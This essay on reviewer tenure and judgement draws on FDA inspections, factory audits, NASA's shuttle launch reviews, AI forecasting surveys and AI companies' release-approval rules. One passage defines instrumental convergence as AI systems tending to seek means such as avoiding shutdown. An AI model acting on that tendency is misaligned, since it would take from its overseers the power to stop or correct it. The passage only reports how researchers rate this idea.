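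On a release board, a reviewer's start date may matter as well as their years of service because of imprinting. People who learned to review when models were weak and approval was routine would probably become stricter as company policy did, but remain more permissive than colleagues who joined later.

### When the same investigator comes back

Patent examiners see a different applicant almost every time, while factory inspectors may return to the same managers and building. The inspectors' position is closer to that of an insider who reviews one company's models for years.

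The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally inspects medical device plants every two years. Each inspection ends with no action, a request for voluntary correction, or official action. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) compared 4,767 of these inspections with 2,863 recalls between 2000 and 2006. According to Cutting Tool Engineering, a trade magazine, Ball preferred recalls to counts of violations because recalls are hard to manipulate and a fall in violations might only mean that a plant had improved.

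Inspection results did help predict recalls. In the study's *Online Appendices A and B*, plants with a clean result had a recall rate about a third lower than plants that faced official action. But the results became an unreliable guide to later recalls as an investigator made more visits to the same plant. Whatever the inspection found, the recall rate was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. The 57% figure is less certain because only 171 of the inspections were third visits.

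Returning investigators did not become measurably more lenient. They called for official action about as often as before, although the estimate is imprecise, and each extra visit could have changed the odds by anything from an 18% decrease to a 27% increase. Their cut-off for official action seems to have stayed the same while their accuracy at that plant fell. The patent examiners showed the reverse pattern. If a plant had fixed whatever its investigator found, that would also have weakened the link between findings and recalls, but its recalls should then have fallen.

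Troubled plants attract more inspections, and so more repeat visits, which could explain the association between repeat visits and recalls. The FDA now chooses plants partly on their compliance record and history of recalls. Ball and colleagues adjusted for each plant's recalls over the previous three years and for the kind of devices it made. The association was slightly stronger in routine inspections alone, and it remained when they compared investigators' repeat visits with their own first visits. Plants with poor previous results were no more likely to get a familiar investigator, though plants with the riskiest class of device were. These checks make the explanation less convincing, but a problem that the FDA knew about and the researchers could not see might still have led to both the repeat visits and the recalls.

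Recall rates differed greatly depending on whether someone else had inspected the plant between an investigator's visits. Of the 1,570 repeat visits, 1,147 directly followed the same investigator's previous inspection, and each was associated with a recall rate about 22% higher. In the other 423, a colleague had inspected the plant in between, and each visit was associated with a rate about 40% lower. Perhaps the colleague caught problems the first investigator had stopped noticing, or the investigator noticed more after a break. If the result holds up, reviewers may not need to be replaced permanently, since one review by someone else could be enough.

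The researchers propose rotating investigators. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) estimates the benefit at 100 fewer recalls a year, a drop of 20%. That estimate depends on repeat visits being the cause of the extra recalls. The study compared existing patterns of visits and did not test a rotation scheme.

### Experience in the trade and familiarity with the site

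Clothing brands and other buyers hire private auditors to check whether their suppliers use child labour, block fire exits or underpay workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, and the researchers compared different audits of the same factory.

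| Audit team | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Includes someone who has audited the factory before | −4% |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | +2% |
| All women, compared with all men | +6% |
| Men and women, compared with all men | +7% |
| Factory or its agent pays, compared with the buyer | −8% |

Factories tend to improve between audits, and a second audit found about 0.9 fewer violations than the first. Having a returning auditor was associated with a further 4% drop, or about 0.3 violations. This is the least robust figure in the table. When Short and colleagues looked only at teams of two or more, or left out each factory's first audit, the drop shrank to about 3% and could have been due to chance.

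General auditing experience had the opposite effect. The predicted number of violations rose from 6.1 for teams whose longest-serving member had two years at the auditing company to 6.7 for those with six years, then levelled off. Auditing experience seems to have helped people find problems, while familiarity with a particular factory may have led them to miss some. Internal reviewers at most AI companies gain both kinds of experience at once because they review only their employer's models. An outside reviewer who works with several companies can gain general experience without becoming as familiar with any one company's models.

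Short and colleagues point out that studies of government inspectors, including patent examiners, found instead that more experienced inspectors were less strict. They don't establish why. One difference is that the patent office gives examiners less time per application with each promotion, so some of the apparent effect of experience there may come from the office's rules.

Training had a clearer effect than formal education. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses would record about one more violation, while a graduate degree made no detectable difference. The courses taught specific skills, such as spotting a falsified payroll. Mixed-gender teams may have done well because they could get more people to talk. In interviews, auditors said women on the factory floor spoke more openly to female auditors, while male managers sometimes found it hard to do so. However,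 mixed teams did not clearly outperform all-female ones.

Who paid for the audit had twice the effect of whether the auditor had been there before. Replacing a familiar reviewer with a new one paid by the same company would therefore leave the larger of the two influences unchanged. Some rules require replacing the whole auditing firm, as California's do every six years for firms that check greenhouse-gas reports.

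The audits cannot be checked against a later outcome such as a recall, so the study cannot show whether a team that records more violations is more accurate or just stricter about trivial ones. Its results on repeat visits agree with those from the device plants, but the device plants provide better evidence because their inspections can be compared with later recalls.

### Fewer decisions, and results that stay hidden

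A release board makes too few decisions to repeat these studies on itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between the newest and longest-serving patent examiners, a researcher would need about 250 decisions each from new and veteran reviewers. At ten releases a year, with each release judged by one group or the other, collecting those 500 decisions would take 50 years. Comparing both groups' votes on the same releases would require fewer cases, but the models and the rules would still change long before the researcher had enough.

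The outcomes are also harder to observe. If the board refuses a model, no one learns whether it would have done harm. An approved model may seem safe for years because nobody capable of misusing it has tried, and when harm does occur, it may be impossible to trace to the model. Lemley and Sampat dealt with a similar problem by using a second patent office's decision on the same application. Outside reviewers who judged a release without knowing the board's decision could provide a comparable check, although they might share its blind spots.

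An examiner's or inspector's name is on each decision, while a board usually issues one joint verdict. If a veteran member's threshold for approval has shifted, the other members may correct it or adopt it, and the verdict won't show which they did. In a young company, most of the board may also have learned the job in the same two or three years. The patent office could compare examiners hired under permissive and strict regimes, but a board whose members all started together allows no such comparison, and their shared habits may look like agreement about the evidence.

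## NASA's launch reviews: insiders who saw the warning signs

Like a release board, NASA's launch reviewers made few decisions and made them jointly. The space shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. But investigators questioned the reviewers afterwards and collected their memos, so we know which reviewers were worried and how long a few of them had served. The loss of Columbia in 2003 led to a second investigation. Because both cases are disasters, they can show how experienced people let a danger through, but we can't use them to estimate how often such people stop one.

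### Four levels of review

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, described a flight readiness review with four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their own hardware was ready, and each level of NASA management then endorsed its readiness to the next level. The head of space flight chaired the final review about two weeks before launch, joined by the agency's chief engineer, the directors of three space centres, the programme and project managers, and senior contractor staff.

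| Level | Who reviewed | For Challenger | Knew before launch that the booster's maker had objected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors | Joseph Kilminster of Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters | Yes |
| III | Project managers at NASA centres | Lawrence Mulloy, booster manager at the Marshall centre | Yes |
| II | Shuttle programme manager | Arnold Aldrich | No |
| I | Associate Administrator for Space Flight | Jesse Moore | No |

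All these people were insiders, since they worked for NASA or one of its contractors. A Mission Management Team took over 48 hours before launch and dealt with late problems such as the weather.

Every level had to endorse a launch, so any level could hold it up. The contractor, Thiokol, had something close to a veto. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he would not recommend a launch if Thiokol opposed it. A project manager could also impose a "launch constraint" for a safety problem serious enough to justify not flying, but the same manager could waive it.

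### How seal damage became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. Nobody expected hot gas to touch either ring. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure instead of closing, which could leave the rings too loose to seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more warnings that his branch chief signed, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

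On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring. Nobody raised this at the top-level review for the third flight. A year later, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver. Several managers still believed the backup ring would nearly always work.

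After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and pointed to a test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% and kept flying. In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each of the next six flights. The managers at Levels I and II did not know about the constraint.

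Mulloy continued because he thought the leak test before that flight had been too weak to reveal a bad seal, and that a higher test pressure would solve the problem. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew that the test could do this. As NASA raised the pressure in steps, the share of flights with damage or leakage at a nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

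Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", because each safe return became a reason to accept the damage next time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named the process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In *Changing NASA*, a chapter of *NASA Cultures* (2006), she explains why each step seemed reasonable at the time. Every flight had anomalies, so damaged rings did not stand out. Accepting the damage once set a precedent for accepting it again. A good flight often followed a bad one, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. When damage became common, it began to look normal. Vaughan rejects carelessness and ignorance as explanations. NASA's staff had followed the rules, which convinced them that they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

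The formula in the first section puts the chance of disaster on the next flight after 24 safe ones at 1 in 26, or about 4%. That estimate ignores the evidence from the used rings. Before Challenger's launch, managers considered temperatures only for the flights with damaged seals, and these ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission looked for the pattern after the accident. But Thiokol's own tests in 1985 had also linked cold to poor sealing. When the engineers moved the metal away from a squeezed ring, the ring stayed in contact at 100°F,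 lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties overnight. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, gathered the company's engineers, and that evening they recommended by teleconference that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. That was the coldest O-ring temperature at any earlier launch. The commission later estimated that the joint was at 31°F at launch.

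Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, described the thick black soot that had leaked past one on the coldest flight. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he could not. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He said the shuttle might have to wait until April under that rule. Hardy said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation.

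Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about 30 minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Then Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, told the head of engineering, Bob Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching.

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that the shuttle was ready, but that night it was trying to prove that the shuttle was not ready. Nobody had enough data on cold O-rings to prove either, so the decision depended on which side had the burden of proof. A release board that requires proof of danger will also tend to approve a model when evidence is thin, as it usually is for new risks.

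The objection went no higher than Marshall. Late that night, Mulloy called Aldrich about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the dispute over the seals because he considered it settled at his level. Marshall's director heard about the dispute at 5 a.m. but did not pass it on because he was outside the reporting line. The launch director later testified that he would have stopped the launch had he known about the temperature limit.

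### Foam strikes on Columbia

During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at about 530 miles per hour, according to investigators' findings published by Spaceflight Now. The damaged wing let in hot gas when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, and all seven crew members died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB, 2003) found that foam loss violated the shuttle's design requirements, but that managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights. The CAIB also criticised the programme's safety staff for staying silent while the organisation tolerated foam strikes "without sufficient engineering justification".

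Vaughan points out two differences between Columbia and Challenger. NASA began accepting damage to the shuttle before it had ever flown, because the designers expected to replace some of its heat-protection tiles after each flight. Also, no worried engineers had written a series of memos about foam before Columbia's last launch. Long experience had led some staff to object to the seals but apparently not to the foam, perhaps because the first generation of staff had learned from the start to treat this kind of damage as routine.

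Engineers became worried after the strike and tried to get satellite images of the wing. Managers blocked the request because it had not gone through the proper channels. Taking the pictures would also have meant turning the shuttle, which would have lengthened the mission and probably delayed a later launch. Managers again asked engineers to prove that there was a danger, even though the engineers needed the images to find out whether there was one.

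### Tenure, hierarchy, schedule or independence?

Length of service does not explain who supported Challenger's launch. Ebeling, who had spent nearly 25 years in solid rocket motors, was among the most worried and had told colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it fixed the seals. Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project for Thiokol and argued for delay at the launch site the night before the launch, had been on the programme for less than three years. Mulloy, who wanted to launch, had been on it only slightly longer, for just over three years. Three people are far too few to measure an effect of length of service.

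Ebeling's training may matter more than his years of service. He had trained in hydraulics, where engineers take great care to protect seals, and he testified that the whole solid rocket industry had a different attitude when he arrived. This fits Kuhn's view that people learn their blind spots from their field, and it suggests that someone can keep an outsider's perspective through a long career.

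The engineers who objected had also grown used to some of the damage. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying at normal temperatures. In December 1985, McDonald asked NASA to close the seal problem in its tracking system, although he noted that a full solution was some time away. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, said he did it "because I was asked to do it". The engineers objected most strongly when the cold went beyond the conditions in which the shuttle had flown before. Mulloy cited the same record of safe flights as evidence that no temperature limit was needed. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about whether past flights were a guide to this one, as the veteran and newcomer do in the first section.

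Hierarchy explains more than length of service does. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer in Thiokol's room spoke in favour of launching, yet four managers made the decision, and the officials above Mulloy never heard the objection. The split was not simply between managers and engineers, though. Hardy said he had discussed the data with several of his advisers at Marshall during the break and none disagreed with him. On Columbia, hierarchy blocked the request for images. Vaughan adds that an "informal chain of command" let one influential person's opinion shape how management saw the risk. This is the clearest sign in either accident that a person's standing outweighed evidence, but she does not link it to length of service.

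The schedule added pressure. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986, and had projected 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission doubted NASA could manage even 15. Vaughan faults the commission for tracing this pressure to NASA's own leaders, but in its recommendation on flight rates, reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the commission blamed the nation's reliance on the shuttle. Pressure alone can't explain the decision to launch, because NASA had called off Challenger's launch on 27 January due to crosswinds and had stopped flights to fix other obvious dangers. Pressure probably mattered most when the evidence was ambiguous.

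NASA's safety staff should have been able to resist that pressure, but they were absent or dependent on the people they checked. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference before the Challenger launch. At Marshall, the head of quality assurance reported to the director responsible for hardware development. In the chief engineer's office at headquarters, one person spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Nobody analysed the trend in seal damage, although such analysis was a standard part of the safety staff's work. On Columbia, safety staff did attend the management meetings, but they relied on the programme for information and raised no objection.

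Even independent reviewers missed the problem with the seals. Most seats on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel were open to people from outside NASA. The panel had followed the shuttle since 1971, but the commission found no sign that it had ever examined the joint. Vaughan notes that such outsiders visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers considered it serious.

Normalization best explains why NASA lived with both defects for years, and hierarchy why the final warnings failed. Weak independence contributed to both. The case against long-serving reviewers is much weaker, although the accounts of Columbia give too little detail about how long individuals had served to test it for that accident. Too little experience can also be dangerous. The historian Brown, writing in the same volume as Vaughan, found that Boeing engineers who used a computer model called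 Crater to predict foam damage did not know its limitations.

### A technical authority outside the programme

After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. NASA created the office but left each centre's safety staff reporting to the centre's director. According to Vaughan, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that these staff were still funded by the activities they were checking, and that later budget cuts had reduced their numbers. NASA had never fully put independent safety oversight in place, so Columbia does not show that such oversight fails.

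The CAIB proposed a stronger version. It called for an independent technical authority with "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them", and a separate safety organisation with line authority over all safety oversight (report text published by Spaceflight Now).

Under that arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint. Someone with no responsibility for the schedule would have had to approve all six waivers, and would probably have noticed how many there were. After a near miss, such as OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026, an AI company faces the same question of who may grant an exception. Independence protects reviewers from the programme's deadlines and budget, but they could still come to accept damage they saw on every flight, as Thiokol's engineers partly did.

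The shuttle's later safety record is weak evidence of whether the remedy worked. After Columbia, the shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before NASA retired it in 2011. But if the risk had stayed at its earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68%.

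## AI experts' forecasts: does experience help with AI itself?

Staff at an AI company could object that AI is nothing like rocket seals or patents, and that people who have built it for years know best what the next model will do. Anyone can check part of that claim by comparing forecasts about AI with the systems that later arrive. Most of these checks compare specialists with outsiders, and few compare veterans with newcomers.

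### A tournament that specialists and generalists both found hard

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament included both specialists in threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. Most superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% of a contest on world politics. The 169 participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

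By late 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
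| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists did better on all four outcomes, but they still gave each one less than a 50% chance. The outcomes were not independent, since a better language model tends to raise every score, so the specialists' error was closer to one large mistake than to four. Had the outcomes been independent, the specialists' figures would have put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 500.

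Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The specialists did worse on clean energy, for example. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and carbon removal, and were closer to the truth only on AI. Some of the AI specialists' advantage may therefore come from optimism about their own technology, much as a lenient reviewer looks skilful when most of the cases are safe.

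Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, so combining forecasts mattered far more than which group they came from.

An earlier contest offers better evidence that subject knowledge helps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters did so by the most. Forecasts by Steinhardt himself and by the crowd on Metaculus, a prediction website, were the best calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities came closest to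 how often the predicted outcomes occurred. However, the evidence for subject knowledge here comes from only one knowledgeable person and a handful of tests.

### A standing panel in 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys a larger group every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts who answered the first survey had an average of 12 years' experience. Events have already caught up with several of their forecasts:

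| Question | When asked | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics | 2025 | 20% chance by 2030 | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

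The apparent five-year error in the coding forecast comes from a test with only 15 problems, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* pointed out. The new model, GPT-5.2, solved five, whereas each of the previous leaders had solved one.

The second forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The experts' date already looks late, although agents may still succeed at these tasks less than 80% of the time.

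The mathematics question remains formally open. It depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution. In Reynolds's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland suggests that this rule may have lowered the panel's forecasts, so a low forecast did not always mean doubt about AI.

Mayland gave a 40% chance by 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said at the start of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. The Riemann proof came about four months after the date this implied, though press reports had linked DeepMind to a different problem. Hassabis had a commercial reason to sound confident, so Mayland had to judge whether to believe him. Still, the remark was a better guide than the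 typical expert's estimate.

One good forecast is weak evidence that insiders generally forecast better. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy experts. But people at the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited and only 8% of those who answered, so the panel may contain too few of them to reveal an advantage. Leaders of those companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In spring 2026 the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrived this century. It is too early to check either forecast, but the panel's errors in the table are underestimates of progress, which is consistent with the company leaders' earlier dates.

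On the panel, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points from 7.86, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39 from 7.50. The experts may have moved less because they hold firmer views, like the veteran with 40 past releases in the first section, but they also started higher and had less distance to move.

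### Seniority, years in the field and knowledge of safety research

Few surveys of AI researchers break down opinions by length of experience. Murphy and colleagues mention one, a 2018 study by Grace and colleagues, in which people with less time in the field and fewer citations expected human-level AI sooner. Progress since then has been faster than most forecasters expected, which favours the junior researchers' view. But no one can score these forecasts yet, and junior researchers were also more likely to answer the survey.

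Murphy and colleagues recorded how long their experts had worked in the field, but they compared forecasts mainly by profession. They also reweighted the answers, partly by years of experience, to match the people they had invited, and the main results hardly changed. This is a weak test of whether experience affects forecasts, because the reweighting raised average experience only from 12 years to 13.

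A mostly junior group did well at forecasting AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey of 421 forecasters, only about one in seven of whom had more than five years' experience in AI. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right on a test of machine learning research, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The expert panel answered different questions, so these results can't show that newcomers forecast better. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level AI at different times, but it did not report accuracy by years of experience.

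Knowledge of safety research is more clearly linked to opinions about risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, grouping them by type of work instead of rank or years of service. About 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The people least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. Asked whether we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, safety researchers averaged 1.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, while academics averaged 2.9 and industry staff 2.7.

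Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek out the arguments. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, and nine in ten people Field contacted did not reply. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that tested whether software developers can tell if AI makes them faster. The 16 developers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then allowed AI on about half of the tasks, chosen at random, and banned it on the rest.

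For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results amount to this:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' prediction beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers were wrong about whether AI sped up or slowed down their work, and months of using the tools barely changed their minds. They never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI, so their daily work did not correct the mistake. Their forecasts were still closer than those of the outside experts, and they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual times when AI was allowed. Knowing the work helped them rank tasks by length but not judge how a new tool changed task times overall. Similarly, a release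 reviewer might be good at ranking models by danger and still misjudge how much a new safeguard reduces that danger.

AI slowed the developers more on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues treat this finding as tentative because it comes from splitting an already small sample.

The result soon went out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). This time the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new group 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included a slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% held back tasks they did not want to do unaided, so the true speed-up was probably larger.

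In early 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects that they remembered the first trial and sensibly corrected for overconfidence, but accepts that they may have corrected too much. If so, they made a mistake typical of experienced people by applying a sound finding about old systems to new ones.

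Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The estimate is based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and it assumes that each line was as useful as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and nobody at METR can yet settle the question.

### Why a good forecaster may be a poor judge of safety

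Benchmark forecasters predict scores on a fixed test by a set date, and they usually have a trend to extend. Release reviewers already have the model's scores and must instead judge what people will do with the model and whether the safeguards will work.

The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis did worse on questions like these than on test scores. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Many had argued that AI could not invent truly new threats, but they underestimated the risk of AI giving meaningful help to people with basic training, which the rating also covered. The answer also depended on OpenAI's judgement, so the forecasters were partly predicting how cautious its reviewers would be.

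A release board could get 37 of 38 forecasts right, an excellent record for a forecaster, and still have approved the one model that caused serious harm. A company could score its board members on how well they predict test results, but a good score would not guarantee good judgement about disasters. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

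### Why nobody can yet score forecasts of catastrophe

In that tournament, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if it advanced rapidly before 2030, and a 2% chance if it advanced slowly.

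Waiting would do little to settle such disagreements. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 1% and the other at 10%. If no catastrophe happens, your trust in the first should rise from 50% to only 0.99/(0.99 + 0.90), or 52%. If one does happen, you would learn whom to trust more too late to act on it.

The estimates may also depend on who answers and how the question is asked. Readers discussing the tournament noted that 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. They also noted that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts, but the institute had not tested this.

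Smaller disasters would be more informative. The median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. If one happens, someone who had trusted superforecasters and the public equally should raise their trust in the superforecasters from 50% to 67%. It would do little to show whether experts or superforecasters are more reliable, because their forecasts are close.

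## Who decides on releases at AI companies now

AI companies mostly appoint their own senior staff to review releases. They can't choose reviewers for their record of forecasting catastrophes, because nobody can yet score such forecasts. The table summarises the rules that four large developers have published and gives the date of each set, because companies revise them often.

| Company and date of rules | Who recommends | Who decides | Term of office |
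|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | One year for advisers, renewable |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who plan the response to a dangerous ability | Internal safety councils | None stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | None stated |

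### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive or their designee appoints the members and the chair. Under OpenAI's rules, members serve one-year terms. Leadership may reappoint them for "continuity of knowledge and experience" as long as the group also has "fresh and timely perspectives". There is no limit on reappointments. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate but sets no interval.

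The one-year term therefore lets the chief executive decide each year whether to keep each member, with no limit on how long a member can serve. The chief executive can replace a member whose knowledge is out of date, or one who objects too often, without giving a reason. Members who know this may soften their objections, so the term could affect their advice even if nobody is ever replaced. Directors at the IETF, the internet standards body, also serve short renewable terms, but a committee chosen by lottery decides whether to nominate them again.

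The group can't block a release. It "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" by withholding its advice, so leadership can decide without it.

The chair makes the group's final decision when one is needed. If five members saw a danger and the chair disagreed, the chief executive would receive a recommendation to release. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information. Staff could therefore find out that the chief executive had overruled the group, but the summary might not show that the group was split.

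Under the rules, the group should also make its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a sensible way to avoid false rejections when everyone knows which safeguards work, but when the risk is new and nobody knows how much protection is enough, it makes the group more likely to ask for too little.

### A rulebook under revision

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The new framework did not change the advisory group's terms, and it refers readers to the older framework for how the company decides on releases.

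Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's change of corporate structure, calls the new document "a watered-down version" of the old one. OpenAI risks penalties in California for breaking the new document's rules, and the campaigners fear that it will be less serious about promises that appear only in the old one. Those promises include halting development of a model at the Critical level, and making the advisory group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough.

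OpenAI says it will keep using both documents, with the older one covering cases where its practices go beyond the law. The newer rules are stricter in some ways. They cover harm from a single incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property, a much lower threshold than the older framework's for severe harm. They also cover the use of AI to manipulate people, which OpenAI had moved out of the older framework. But the campaigners' concern about enforcement is reasonable, because the advisory group's one-year terms appear only in the older document, and it is unclear whether a reference to them in the newer one makes them binding.

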